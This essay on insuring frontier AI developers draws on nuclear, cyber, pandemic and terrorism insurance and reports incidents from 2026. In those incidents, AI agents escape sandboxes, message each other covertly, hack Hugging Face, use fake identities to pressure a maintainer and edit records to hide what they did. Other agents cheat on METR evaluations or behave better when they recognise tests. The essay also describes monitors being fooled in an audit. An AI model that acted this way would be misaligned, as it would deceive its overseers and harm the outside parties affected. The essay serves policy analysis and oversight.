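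The retrospective premium is an extra payment that operators owe only if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, the operators of all large reactors then share the excess. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the maximum at $158 million per reactor, plus up to 5% more if the money runs out. With 95 reactors in the plan, that provides about $15 billion. *Price-Anderson Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) gives an annual cap of $24.7 million per reactor, so collecting the full $158 million from each would take more than six years.

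An operator whose reactor caused the accident would owe about 1% of the total for that reactor, no more than other operators would owe for each of theirs. So a plant's own performance affects only its ordinary premium, through the operating-history adjustment and the Engineering Rating Factor, and not the refund or the retrospective premium.

The Substack writer aashishreddy argues that the shared bill gave operators a reason to monitor one another and is part of why INPO exists. This is plausible, since another company's accident could cost an operator $158 million per reactor, far more than any likely surcharge on a premium of about $1 million. But operators would have that incentive even if ANI charged every plant the same premium.

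### One accident in 400 reactor-years

Trout's main evidence that nuclear insurers priced the risk accurately is a 1981 study that worked backwards from their premiums. By his account, it found that insurers expected serious reactor core damage about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The Rasmussen report, a 1975 government-commissioned study, had estimated once in 20,000. The insurers had hardly any claims to work from, but Trout says a 1992 review of historical accidents showed that their estimate was more accurate.

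The timing of the two estimates makes this less impressive. The 1981 study, *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues), estimates what utilities would pay to insure one another against the cost of closing plants early. It derives accident probabilities from the 1981 revenue of existing insurance programs. Insurers knew by then that a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted down in 1979, but the Rasmussen report was written before that accident.

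Premiums also include much more than expected losses. The illustrative developer pays $80 million a year for $2 billion of cover, or 4% of the limit. Treating that 4% as the annual chance of a loss would imply one catastrophe every 25 years, but the insurer estimates one every 100 years. If expected losses also made up a quarter of nuclear premiums, a chance of 1 in 400 inferred from those premiums would correspond to an insurer's estimate of 1 in 1,600.

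Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that insurers charge extra for uncertainty. He thinks this is probably to avoid the winner's curse, in which the insurer that most underestimates a risk offers the lowest price and wins the customer. Chernick and colleagues used a model of insurance premiums to estimate probabilities from revenue, so their result depends on how much of the premium the model treats as expected loss.

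ANI's liability premiums show how much this choice matters. The table starts from the average 2019 premium for a site with one reactor and $450 million of cover. It assumes ANI will refund, spend and retain the same shares of that premium as it did of 2008 premiums.

| Part of the premium treated as expected loss | Amount a year | Implied chance of a loss that uses the whole limit |
|---|---|---|
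| All of it | $987,000 | 1 in 460 |
| What remains after the refund | $296,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Only the part of the claims fund that ANI did not refund | $57,000 | 1 in 7,900 |

The first row is too high because it counts money that ANI will probably return. The last row is probably too low, since it reflects a decade in which no American plant had a catastrophe. The insurers' estimate could be almost anywhere in between.

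NRC's *Changes in Probability of Core Damage Accidents* (1992) also offers weaker support than Trout suggests, because it used estimated probabilities rather than a count of accidents. For each event that had gone part of the way towards core damage, analysts estimated the chance that it would have gone the rest of the way, then added up those chances for each year. This is a sensible use of scarce data, but the result depends on the analysts' models.

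The record since then suggests that 1 in 400 is now much too high. With about 100 reactors operating in the United States, that rate would mean a serious accident about every four years, but no American power reactor has had core damage since Three Mile Island. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,300 per reactor-year, based on more than 4,000 reactor-years without such an accident. The insurers may still have been right about the reactors of 1981, because plants became safer after 1979, but this record suggests their estimate was cautious.

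Trout also points out that ANI's members now keep more of the risk, which he takes as a sign of growing confidence. Their share of each policy rose from 31% in 1998 to 66% in 2019, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. But after adjusting for inflation, the maximum policy fell from $546 million in 1957 to $450 million in 2019, whereas confident insurers would presumably have offered more cover.

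### Cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism

Trout compares the nuclear record with three other kinds of insurance, using loss ratios (claims divided by premiums) where he can. Insurers usually aim for a ratio of 40% to 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% suggests they charged too much.

In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion of insured losses. The industry's loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was only 32.4%, lower than in earlier years, and premiums stayed stable through 2019. Trout concludes that insurers had already priced in such attacks. But $3 billion of claims at that ratio would require more than $9 billion of premiums, and the American cyber insurance market was far smaller, so much of the loss must have fallen on other policies or in other countries. The drug company Merck, for example,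 claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers.

Cyber insurers' loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and they quickly raised their premiums. Trout attributes the rise to the pandemic, when employees began working from home on poorly secured systems and criminals exploited people's fear. Loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels, which fits his explanation. But insurers have also required customers to improve their security, such as by using multi-factor authentication, and that could have reduced losses whatever caused the rise.

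Trout acknowledges that some of cyber insurers' profits come from excluding catastrophic attacks and setting low limits on coverage for them. These insurers also haven't yet faced a loss as bad as the ones they fear. One 2023 estimate put insured losses in the United States from a 1-in-250-year cyber catastrophe at $30 billion, ten times the insured cost of NotPetya.

The COVID-19 pandemic tested insurers' prices, and the results depended on the type of cover. Life insurers came through fairly well. They had planned for a sudden rise in deaths, using data from past epidemics and epidemiological models, and rules such as the EU's Solvency II required them to hold capital for a pandemic. Insurers that sold business interruption cover, which replaces a firm's lost income when it has to close, took heavy losses. They hadn't foreseen long lockdowns, and many believed their policies excluded pandemics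 until courts ruled otherwise.

Before September 11, 2001, standard commercial policies in the United States usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. Earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars hadn't changed this. The attacks that day caused insured losses of $32.5 billion, and insurers responded by excluding terrorism or charging far more for it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Specialist firms now sell models of terrorism risk, which underwriters consider highly uncertain but better than nothing. There is some evidence that prices differ between industries.

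Arceneaux and colleagues report that the attacks also led several companies to leave ANI, because its policies cover terrorism at nuclear plants. ANI still provides this cover only because the federal government reinsures it. Without that support, ANI would probably replace its separate policy limits for terrorism with a single limit shared by the whole industry.

### Recognized and unrecognized dangers

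Trout concludes from these cases that insurers competently price dangers they have recognized, even when unsure of their likelihood, but fail badly with dangers they haven't considered. COVID-19 is good evidence for this, because insurers faced the same disease at the same time and those that had modelled it did much better than those that hadn't.

The nuclear and cyber records are weaker evidence, because an insurer can profit for years even if it has underpriced a rare disaster. It could sell the illustrative policy for $10 million a year, half the pure premium, and still have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. If it did, its loss ratio would be zero, which by Trout's measure would suggest that it had charged too much.

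Recognized and unrecognized dangers are also easier to tell apart in hindsight. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, so insurers knew in 2001 that such attacks were possible, but they hadn't charged for the risk. Business interruption insurers knew about pandemics but had not worked out how one would lead to claims under their policies. Trout treats both as unrecognized dangers, though few people would have described terrorism that way in 2000.

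His conclusion may work better in the narrower form that insurers do fairly well when they understand how a disaster would turn into claims under particular policies. Widespread worry about AI catastrophes doesn't give insurers this understanding. An insurer could price an AI developer's liability carefully and still overlook the claims that an accident would also cause under policies it had sold to the developer's customers. Trout points out that governments, markets and businesses missed the same dangers as insurers in 2001 and 2020, so a regulator setting a fee might do no better.

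### Pricing a market and pricing a policyholder

An insurer can set accurate prices for a whole market and still charge every customer the wrong amount. In the earlier example of two developers with annual risks of 0.5% and 1.5%, an insurer that covered both at the average pure premium would collect as much as it expected to pay out. Its long-run loss ratio would look healthy, but the safer developer would pay too much, the riskier one would pay too little, and neither would have a financial reason to become safer.

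Most of the evidence above is about whole markets. Trout notes that cyber insurers' loss ratios are little help in judging how accurately they price individual customers. The evidence on terrorism only covers differences between industries. Of his four cases, only nuclear insurance has evidence about individual policyholders, which comes from correlations between the Engineering Rating Factor and other assessments. Even there, a premium depends more on a reactor's size and location than on how well its operator runs it.

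Trout expects the first prices for AI risk to be just as crude. He accepts the criticism, based on cyber insurers' experience, that it will be hard to price an individual company's technological risk. Premiums would depend mostly on easily verified facts, such as the scale of a developer's operations and the industries that use its products. He argues that such premiums could still discourage developers from deploying AI too quickly or too widely.

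That seems right for activity, but it does little to encourage care. If the illustrative developer paid by the hour of agent operation, it would have a reason to limit its hours but would get no discount for buying the $6 million safety measure. Trout's alternative is for insurers to refuse cover to developers that lack specific protections, for example against malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI system reads. An insurer would then only need to know that a protection is worth having, not how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

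### Nuclear conditions that frontier AI lacks

Nuclear insurers can inspect the same reactor for decades. aashishreddy points out that reactor designs are relatively stable, physics limits the ways they can fail, and past incidents help to calibrate risk models. But frontier AI systems change rapidly, and their failures are poorly understood. It may also be harder to prove what caused the harm. If someone used an AI model's output to help make a biological weapon, several people's decisions could come between the developer's actions and the harm.

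The nuclear industry also has engineering models that the regulator and operators can compare. The NRC has built 68 standardized risk models covering all 94 reactors operating when Arceneaux and colleagues wrote their report. Each model traces how equipment failures and human errors could lead to an accident, and NRC staff have checked the models against the operators' own. Even so, in an earlier program that examined earthquakes, fires and other hazards, estimates of how often core damage would occur varied by several orders of magnitude between plants, partly because analysts used different methods. But an underwriter can at least see where two estimates differ. No comparable models trace how a flaw in an AI system could lead to a $2 billion loss.

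Nuclear underwriters can also draw on long inspection records. American Nuclear Insurers has insured reactor operators since 1958, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors documented 422 findings in 2019, more than 99% of which were of very low significance. These minor findings let an underwriter compare a plant with dozens of others even when none has had an accident. Insurers can't build a similar record for frontier AI developers because there are only a few of them and their models change too often.

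Finally, American law limits nuclear liability. In 2020 the limit was about $13.4 billion for one accident, and ANI's basic policy covered only the first $450 million. That policy protects anyone who may have contributed to the accident, except the federal government, so insurers don't face claims from the same accident under many suppliers' policies. A frontier developer has no such limit, and one accident could lead to claims against the developer, its cloud provider and its customers.

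Trout proposed in 2024 that lawmakers make developers solely liable for certain AI catastrophes, whether or not they were at fault, cap what they owe, and require them to carry insurance. He argued that a cap far above $200 billion would do little to make developers more careful and would mainly reduce their activity. A lower cap would make the risk easier to insure but leave more of the harm out of the price.

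## Using near misses, tests and audits in place of losses

Catastrophes are too rare for an insurer to judge from them how risky a developer is, but near misses happen more often. A near miss, also called a precursor, is an event that caused little or no harm but went part of the way towards a catastrophe. An insurer that knows how often a developer has near misses, and how likely each was to end in catastrophe, can calculate a pure premium without waiting for a loss. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has used near misses to estimate risk since 1979. For frontier AI, an insurer could also use model tests, audits of safety controls and agent logs.

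### How the NRC analyzes near misses

American law requires nuclear operators to report every failure of a safety function and every departure from the terms of their license. NRC staff screen out the unimportant reports and place each remaining event on an event tree. This diagram begins with a fault, such as a loss of outside power, and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. The staff treat what happened as certain and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to damage to the reactor's core (Sattison, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, 2004).

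In March 2024, for example, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire. The reactor shut down automatically, an emergency diesel generator took over one of the safety circuits, and the fire brigade put out the fire in 41 minutes. The analysts put the chance of core damage at 6 in a million, below that plant's threshold of 18 in a million, so they didn't count the fire as a precursor. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) shows that 165 event reports that year produced only nine precursors. NRC staff found a tenth through an inspection, without an event report.

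A near miss can also be a period when a safeguard was not working. If the annual rate of catastrophe is r, the chance of one in T years is 1 − e^(−r × T). *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) gives this formula for core damage, and subtracts the normal chance over the same period to find the risk that the fault added. Suppose the illustrative developer's monitoring of its agents fails for 90 days, raising its annual rate of catastrophe from 0.6% to 3%. The chance of a catastrophe in those 90 days rises from about 0.15% to 0.74%. On a $2 billion policy, the fault adds about $12 million to the expected loss, even if no catastrophe occurs.

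### From near misses to a price

To turn near misses into a price, an insurer multiplies the frequency of each type by its chance of becoming a catastrophe, then adds up the results:

estimated catastrophe rate = sum of (frequency × chance that such an event becomes a catastrophe)

Suppose the illustrative developer's only type of near miss is an agent breaking out of a test environment. The developer has 12 breakouts a year, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe that uses up the $2 billion limit. The estimated rate of catastrophe is 12 ÷ 2,000, or 0.6% a year, so the pure premium is $12 million. A competitor with four breakouts a year has an estimated rate of 0.2% and a pure premium of $4 million.

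Near misses can separate these two developers quickly. If the events are independent, a developer that averages 12 near misses a year has less than a 1% chance of having four or fewer in a given year. An insurer that started from even odds and relied only on catastrophes would need more than 700 years without one to be 95% sure it was insuring the safer developer.

The weak point is the 1 in 2,000, because no one has a record of AI near misses turning into catastrophes.

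| Near misses a year | Chance that each becomes a catastrophe | Annual rate | Illustrative pure premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.6% | $12 million |
| 4 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.2% | $4 million |
| 12 | 1 in 200 | 6% | $120 million |
| 4 | 1 in 200 | 2% | $40 million |

If the true chance is 1 in 200 for both developers, both prices should be ten times higher. The developer with 12 near misses should still pay three times as much as the other, because the error is the same for both. If instead the chance is 1 in 2,000 for the developer with 12 near misses and 1 in 200 for the one with four, perhaps because the second developer's agents can access more dangerous systems, the correct pure premiums are $12 million and $40 million. An insurer that used 1 in 2,000 for both would charge the riskier developer a third of what it charged the safer one.

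Errors of this size are possible even in nuclear power, which has far better models. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) claims that nuclear events costing more than $1 billion are about a hundred times as frequent as analysts have estimated. An error that large would turn the illustrative 0.6% into 60%.

Counting near misses would avoid the guess, but it could move prices in the wrong direction. NRC analysts identified 169 precursors for 1969–79, about 15 a year, and 58 for 1980–81, or 29 a year. Yet their estimate of severe core damage fell from 2.3 to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, because the later events had come much less close to an accident. Hunter attributes about 65% of the total risk from the 74 precursors of 2015–24 to two of them. An insurer that counted all 74 equally would give those two less than 3% of the weight. *The fair reward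 problem* (2019) suggests measuring how close a near miss came by its chance of becoming an accident, which is sensible if someone can estimate that chance.

Adding up the chances can also count the same danger twice. Suppose a catastrophe requires a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and a monitor to fail together, and each fails independently in 1 of every 100 escape attempts. They should fail together about once in 10,000 attempts. Over those attempts, the insurer would see about 100 failures of each safeguard, and would count a 1% chance of catastrophe for every failure. Adding these chances gives two expected catastrophes, twice the true figure. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the simple sum with three other methods because of concern about this upward bias. It can't measure the error in any of the four, since the true rate of core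 damage is unknown.

The lack of an agreed event tree for AI is a bigger obstacle. Even the NRC could not place every event on its trees. For 1990, its analysts identified 28 precursors, along with 53 other potentially significant events that were impractical to analyze or lacked enough information. An AI insurer would probably have to judge nearly every near miss without a tree, so its estimates would be more useful for comparing similar developers than for setting the overall price.

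### Classifying the 2026 incidents

Reported incidents are AI's closest equivalent to the NRC's event reports. If frontier AI had a rating bureau like NCCI that applied the same rules to every developer, the bureau would have had several difficult cases to classify in 2026.

The best-documented case began in May, while OpenAI was training research models that it didn't plan to release. In many of the training environments, agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages through an internal software server and to reach the internet. In July, during tests of how well they could exploit software flaws, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message on May 12, and an internal team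 noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. The people leading the response to a related outage in July didn't know about the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

A bureau could record this as one incident or as a series of near misses starting in May. It could also treat the weeks of unintended internet access as a period when a safeguard was broken, using the NRC's method for out-of-service equipment. Hugging Face suffered a break-in, so the events were both a small loss and a near miss for something worse.

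A case disclosed in August by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, shows how much the unit of counting matters. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The most serious actions came from an agent that submitted harmful code to an open-source project, then used fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The AI Incident Database records all of this as a single entry, *Incident 1633*.

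The table shows what the illustrative developer's pure premium would be if all these events were on its record for one year and the insurer assumed each counted event had a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe.

| What the bureau counts | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Total | Illustrative pure premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 19 | $19 million |
| Runs with such an action | 9 | 1 | 10 | $10 million |
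| Database entries | 1, shared | 1, shared | 1 | $1 million |

A careful bureau would give a whole incident a higher chance than a single action, but it would first have to choose one unit and use it for everyone. It would also need to divide by exposure. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the public internet that later agents found and used. Much of the behavior came from a single agent's sustained effort, so the results are weaker evidence of a difference between models than nine separate failures would be.

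It isn't obvious whose record these events belong on. Anthropic and OpenAI built the models, but AISI gave them internet access, turned off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs wrongly led the agent to think it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. A developer would reasonably object to paying more for an evaluator's mistakes. It might also argue that incidents under test conditions should not count at all. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack. That matters for the risk from those products, but an internal test harmed Hugging Face, and a policy for harm to others might have to cover such tests.

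The research organization METR already has something like a bureau's classification in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The list scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception, and 25 cases involve both. METR began the list for a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The two scores would let a bureau compare incidents at all four companies, but they don't measure the chance of a catastrophe. For example, an agent that lies about deleting a test file could score higher for deception than one that openly copies a dangerous model.

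Public databases are even harder to turn into a price. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that also rates the severity of the harm. AISI's case would presumably score low because it caused no known harm, but an insurer would care about it far more than about most false statements by chatbots. The databases also don't record how much each system was used, and a developer can keep an internal incident out of them by not disclosing it.

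### Tests of capability and safety

Tests produce results on demand, so an insurer doesn't have to wait for an incident. Capability tests measure what a model can do, and safety tests measure how it tends to behave. A model that can break into a power grid is more dangerous than one that can't, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on who uses it, what it can access and whether it would attempt the attack.

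METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its time horizon in three ways. The table adds an illustrative charge of $200,000 per hour of time horizon.

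| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Illustrative charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | $2.3 million |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | $14.2 million |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given | More than $54 million |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The standard rule, which counts each instance of cheating as a failure, would also make a model that cheats look less capable and so lower any premium based on capability. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. An insurer should treat that as a warning, and would need to price the rate of cheating separately from the time horizon.

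Models that recognize tests create a different bias. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 2% of real tasks, but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves safely in those. The tests would show a rate of only 0.4%. A competitor's model that behaves dangerously in 1% of real tasks and never recognizes a test would show a rate of 1%. An insurer that priced in proportion to these rates would charge the competitor two and a half times as much, even though the competitor's model behaves dangerously half as often. Running more tests of the same kind would make the insurer more confident in the wrong ranking.

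METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Tests could also overstate misbehavior, since a model that thinks it is in a fictional exercise may do things it would avoid in reality. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that their actions were real, and described the evidence so far as mixed. Its figure of 10 in 122 could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use.

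METR found the misbehavior it saw partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and shared information about it. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. This is a serious problem for performance-contingent charges. A developer whose tests showed half as many violations as last year would expect a discount, but the insurer could not tell from the tests alone whether the model had become safer or better at hiding violations.

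Developers also have a lot of control over outside tests. OpenAI gave METR access to the model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An insurer could do better by making the right to test, and to use the results, a condition of cover.

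### Audits of controls

An audit examines the controls meant to keep a model from causing a catastrophe, such as network restrictions, monitoring and security for the model's files. It is useful for pricing if those controls would stop the kinds of accident the policy covers and the auditor checks that they work.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an audit of this kind. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a rogue AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion depends on models continuing to plan where monitors can read it. An insurer could still learn more from this exercise than from a policy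 document stating that Anthropic monitors its agents.

Most insurance audits are much less thorough. Schwarcz and Wolff report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurers rely on long questionnaires, which often miss how a company has actually set up its safeguards. Insurers avoid more intrusive checks because they fear losing customers to competitors. They base most premiums on revenue or industry, so better security earns little or no discount. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, and doubt that most insurers have the technical experts to do better.

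Trout, Dattani and Kvist are more optimistic in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, though all three work for or advise a company that sells AI standards and audits. They point to Underwriters' Laboratories, which insurers funded to test electrical products, and to the crash ratings of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. But they accept that insurers can't reward good behavior effectively until someone can model the risk accurately. In both of their examples, testers could burn or crash products repeatedly, and the results closely resembled the accidents they wanted to prevent.

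Insurers may be able to fund better audits for catastrophe policies than they have for cyber policies, because the premiums are larger. A $2 million audit would be 2.5% of the illustrative developer's $80 million premium, but more than the entire premium of most cyber policies. If every insurer used the same bureau's audits, a developer could not avoid them by changing insurers.

Even thorough inspections may not separate developers enough to justify different prices. NRC inspectors spend thousands of hours on each reactor, yet they put 90 of 95 reactors in the highest performance category for 2025 and the other five in the next one, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Nearly all the plants may be well run, but an insurer that priced by category would charge those 90 the same amount.

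The scope of an audit matters as much as its quality. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to analyze only the events of July 7 to 13 in the Hugging Face incident. That left out the eight weeks after the first message on May 12, when a response could have prevented the attack. OpenAI described some of those weeks in its own report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.

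### Operating logs

Operating logs record what agents do, including the commands they run, the systems they contact and often their written reasoning for each step. They also supply the exposure base, such as hours of operation, that incident databases lack. Logs from ordinary use are less likely than test results to be distorted by a model detecting that it is being tested, although a model may still behave differently when its context suggests that it is being monitored.

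OpenAI's logs contained warning signs before the July attack. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. It found that as training went on, agents more often probed for hidden files, tested the limits of their tools and communicated without permission. An insurer tracking how often agents did these things might have raised the premium in June, but OpenAI found the pattern with monitors it had improved after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

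Developers control their own logs, and agents may be able to interfere with them. In AISI's case, an agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes storing evidence with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the file. An insurer could then check that a log had not changed since the developer stored it, but not that the log was complete or accurate. The agents' activity would therefore have to be recorded on a system that they could not reach.

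Using logs to set prices could also make the logs less informative. METR praised OpenAI for not training its model against its written reasoning, because such training can teach a model to hide its intentions. If each suspicious line of reasoning raised the illustrative developer's premium, the developer would have a financial reason to train the model not to write such lines. An insurer could reduce this incentive by basing the price on the agents' actions and using their written reasoning to investigate incidents.

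### Why a developer might not report

All four kinds of evidence become harder to collect once they affect the price. A developer that cares only about money will report a near miss only if:

chance of discovery × penalty for concealment ≥ increase in premium from reporting

In the earlier example, each near miss adds $1 million to the illustrative developer's annual pure premium. If the insurer counts it for three years, as NCCI does with claims, reporting it costs the developer $3 million. If concealment has a one in five chance of being discovered, the penalty must be at least $15 million to offset the savings from hiding the near miss. Reporting can also bring lawsuits and bad publicity, which would raise the required penalty. Slides from the AI Incident Database describe this conflict, in which the same data can be used both to improve safety and to support product liability claims.

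Without such a penalty, an insurer may charge honest developers more than those that hide incidents. Suppose two developers each have 12 near misses a year, but one reports all 12 and the other reports only four. The first would have a pure premium of $12 million and the second $4 million. The insurer can't tell from the reports alone whether the second developer is hiding incidents or is three times safer.

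A developer can get the same discount by not looking for incidents, and a penalty for concealment wouldn't apply to incidents it never noticed. Auditors could correct for this by staging violations and measuring what share the developer catches, much as METR's researcher did. If a developer reports four near misses a year but catches only a third of the staged ones, it has probably had about 12. The correction works only if the staged violations are as hard to detect as the real ones.

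Nuclear power has largely solved the reporting problem through inspection and punishment. The NRC permanently bases inspectors at every plant, so it can easily detect a failure to report, and the potential penalties are severe. Sattison, who helped build the program's risk models, calls compliance "virtually absolute". AI developers have no equivalent of resident inspectors, and a rogue agent's messages on an internal server are harder for outsiders to notice than a reactor shutdown.

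The agency that collects near-miss reports could also protect those who report by promising to keep the reports confidential and not use them against the company. A possible model for a neutral collector is the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a US statistics agency that compiles and publishes data on equipment failures in offshore oil and gas in its *Precursor Safety Data Publications*. With full confidentiality, however, an insurer would not know which developer reported a near miss, so it could use the data to set the class average but not to charge one developer more than another.

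An insurer could partly protect against concealment by charging developers less for near misses they report than for those auditors discover. If auditors have a one in five chance of discovering an unreported near miss, the surcharge for it would have to be at least five times that for a reported one to remove the expected saving from hiding it. A developer that would pay $1 million for reporting a near miss would then pay at least $5 million if auditors discovered it instead.

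Insurers can already impose a much larger penalty, since they can often cancel a policy if the customer concealed important facts. The threat of losing $2 billion of cover after a catastrophe would strongly deter a developer that could otherwise survive. It would matter less to one that expected the catastrophe to bankrupt it anyway. Cancelling the policy would also deprive the people harmed of the insurance money.

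### What state laws will supply

Legislation could provide some of this data without relying on insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that most early cyber policies covered only breaches of personal data, largely because state laws required companies to report those breaches, which gave insurers some data. They support California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, because it requires large AI developers to report on risks and safeguards instead of expanding their liability.

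SB 53 will probably produce few near misses for an insurer to count. It requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. But most categories of critical safety incident only cover cases where someone has been harmed. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to produce that behavior. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack met that definition. The AISI case seems to fall outside it, because the agent deceived an open-source developer, not Anthropic.

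The penalty is also too small to outweigh the premium increases in the example above. Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 limits fines to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Reporting a near miss would cost the example's developer $3 million. The expected fine for not reporting it would be $200,000 with a one in five chance of discovery, and at most $1 million if discovery were certain.

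California exempts the incident reports from public records requests. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines the reports and removes identifying details. The summary could help insurers estimate the average risk across developers. To price cover for an individual developer, an insurer would have to require copies of its reports as a condition of cover.

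SB 53 doesn't require independent audits, but Illinois is due to require audits of frontier developers from 2028. The value of these audits for pricing will depend on whether auditors test the controls or only check that a developer followed its own safety plan, which could be weak. Insurers could justify charging two developers different prices based on their audits only if they had access to the detailed findings and the auditors used similar methods at each company.

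## Setting the benchmark and the payment rule

An insurer or regulator with a reliable count of near misses still has to turn that count into a charge. A simple rule compares the developer's near-miss rate with a benchmark and adjusts a standard charge in proportion to the difference:

charge = standard charge × [1 + β × (s − b) ÷ b]

Here s is the developer's near-miss rate (near misses divided by exposure), b is the benchmark rate and β (beta) is the strength of the adjustment. With β at 0.5, a developer whose rate is 20% above the benchmark pays 10% more than the standard charge, and one 20% below it pays 10% less. With β at 0, every developer pays the same.

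The best β depends on how closely near misses track the risk. Suppose a developer with the benchmark number of near misses, 5 a year, has an expected loss of $20 million, which is 1% of the illustrative $2 billion policy. If its risk is proportional to its near misses, each near miss represents $4 million of expected loss, and β must be 1 for the charge to match. If half of the risk comes from dangers that produce no near misses, each near miss represents $2 million, and β should be 0.5.

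### Fixed, peer and own-past benchmarks

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, have equal exposure but near-miss rates of 4, 6 and 8. The standard charge is $20 million and β is 0.5. Last year A and B had the same rates as now, but C's rate was 16.

| Developer | Near-miss rate | Charge with a fixed benchmark of 5 | Charge with the peer average of 6 | Charge with last year's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
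| A | 4 | $18 million | $16.7 million | $20 million |
| B | 6 | $22 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| C | 8 | $26 million | $23.3 million | $15 million |

Only the fixed benchmark makes the industry pay more when the whole industry becomes more dangerous. If all three rates doubled, the charges would rise to $26 million, $34 million and $42 million. But somebody has to choose the benchmark of 5, and nobody knows what near-miss rate a careful AI developer should have. The charges would also rise if better monitoring doubled the number of near misses that developers noticed, even if the risk stayed the same.

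The peer average avoids both problems. The regulator doesn't need to know what a good rate is, and a change in monitoring that affects all developers equally doesn't change the charges. But a real doubling of the danger for all of them wouldn't change the charges either. At rates of 8, 12 and 16, the developers would still pay $16.7 million, $20 million and $23.3 million.

In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed a similar method for regulating local monopolies, which he called yardstick competition. If a regulator covers each firm's costs, the firms have no reason to cut them. Under his method, the regulator instead sets each firm's price from the average costs of similar firms elsewhere. A firm that cuts its costs keeps the whole saving, because its own costs don't affect its price.

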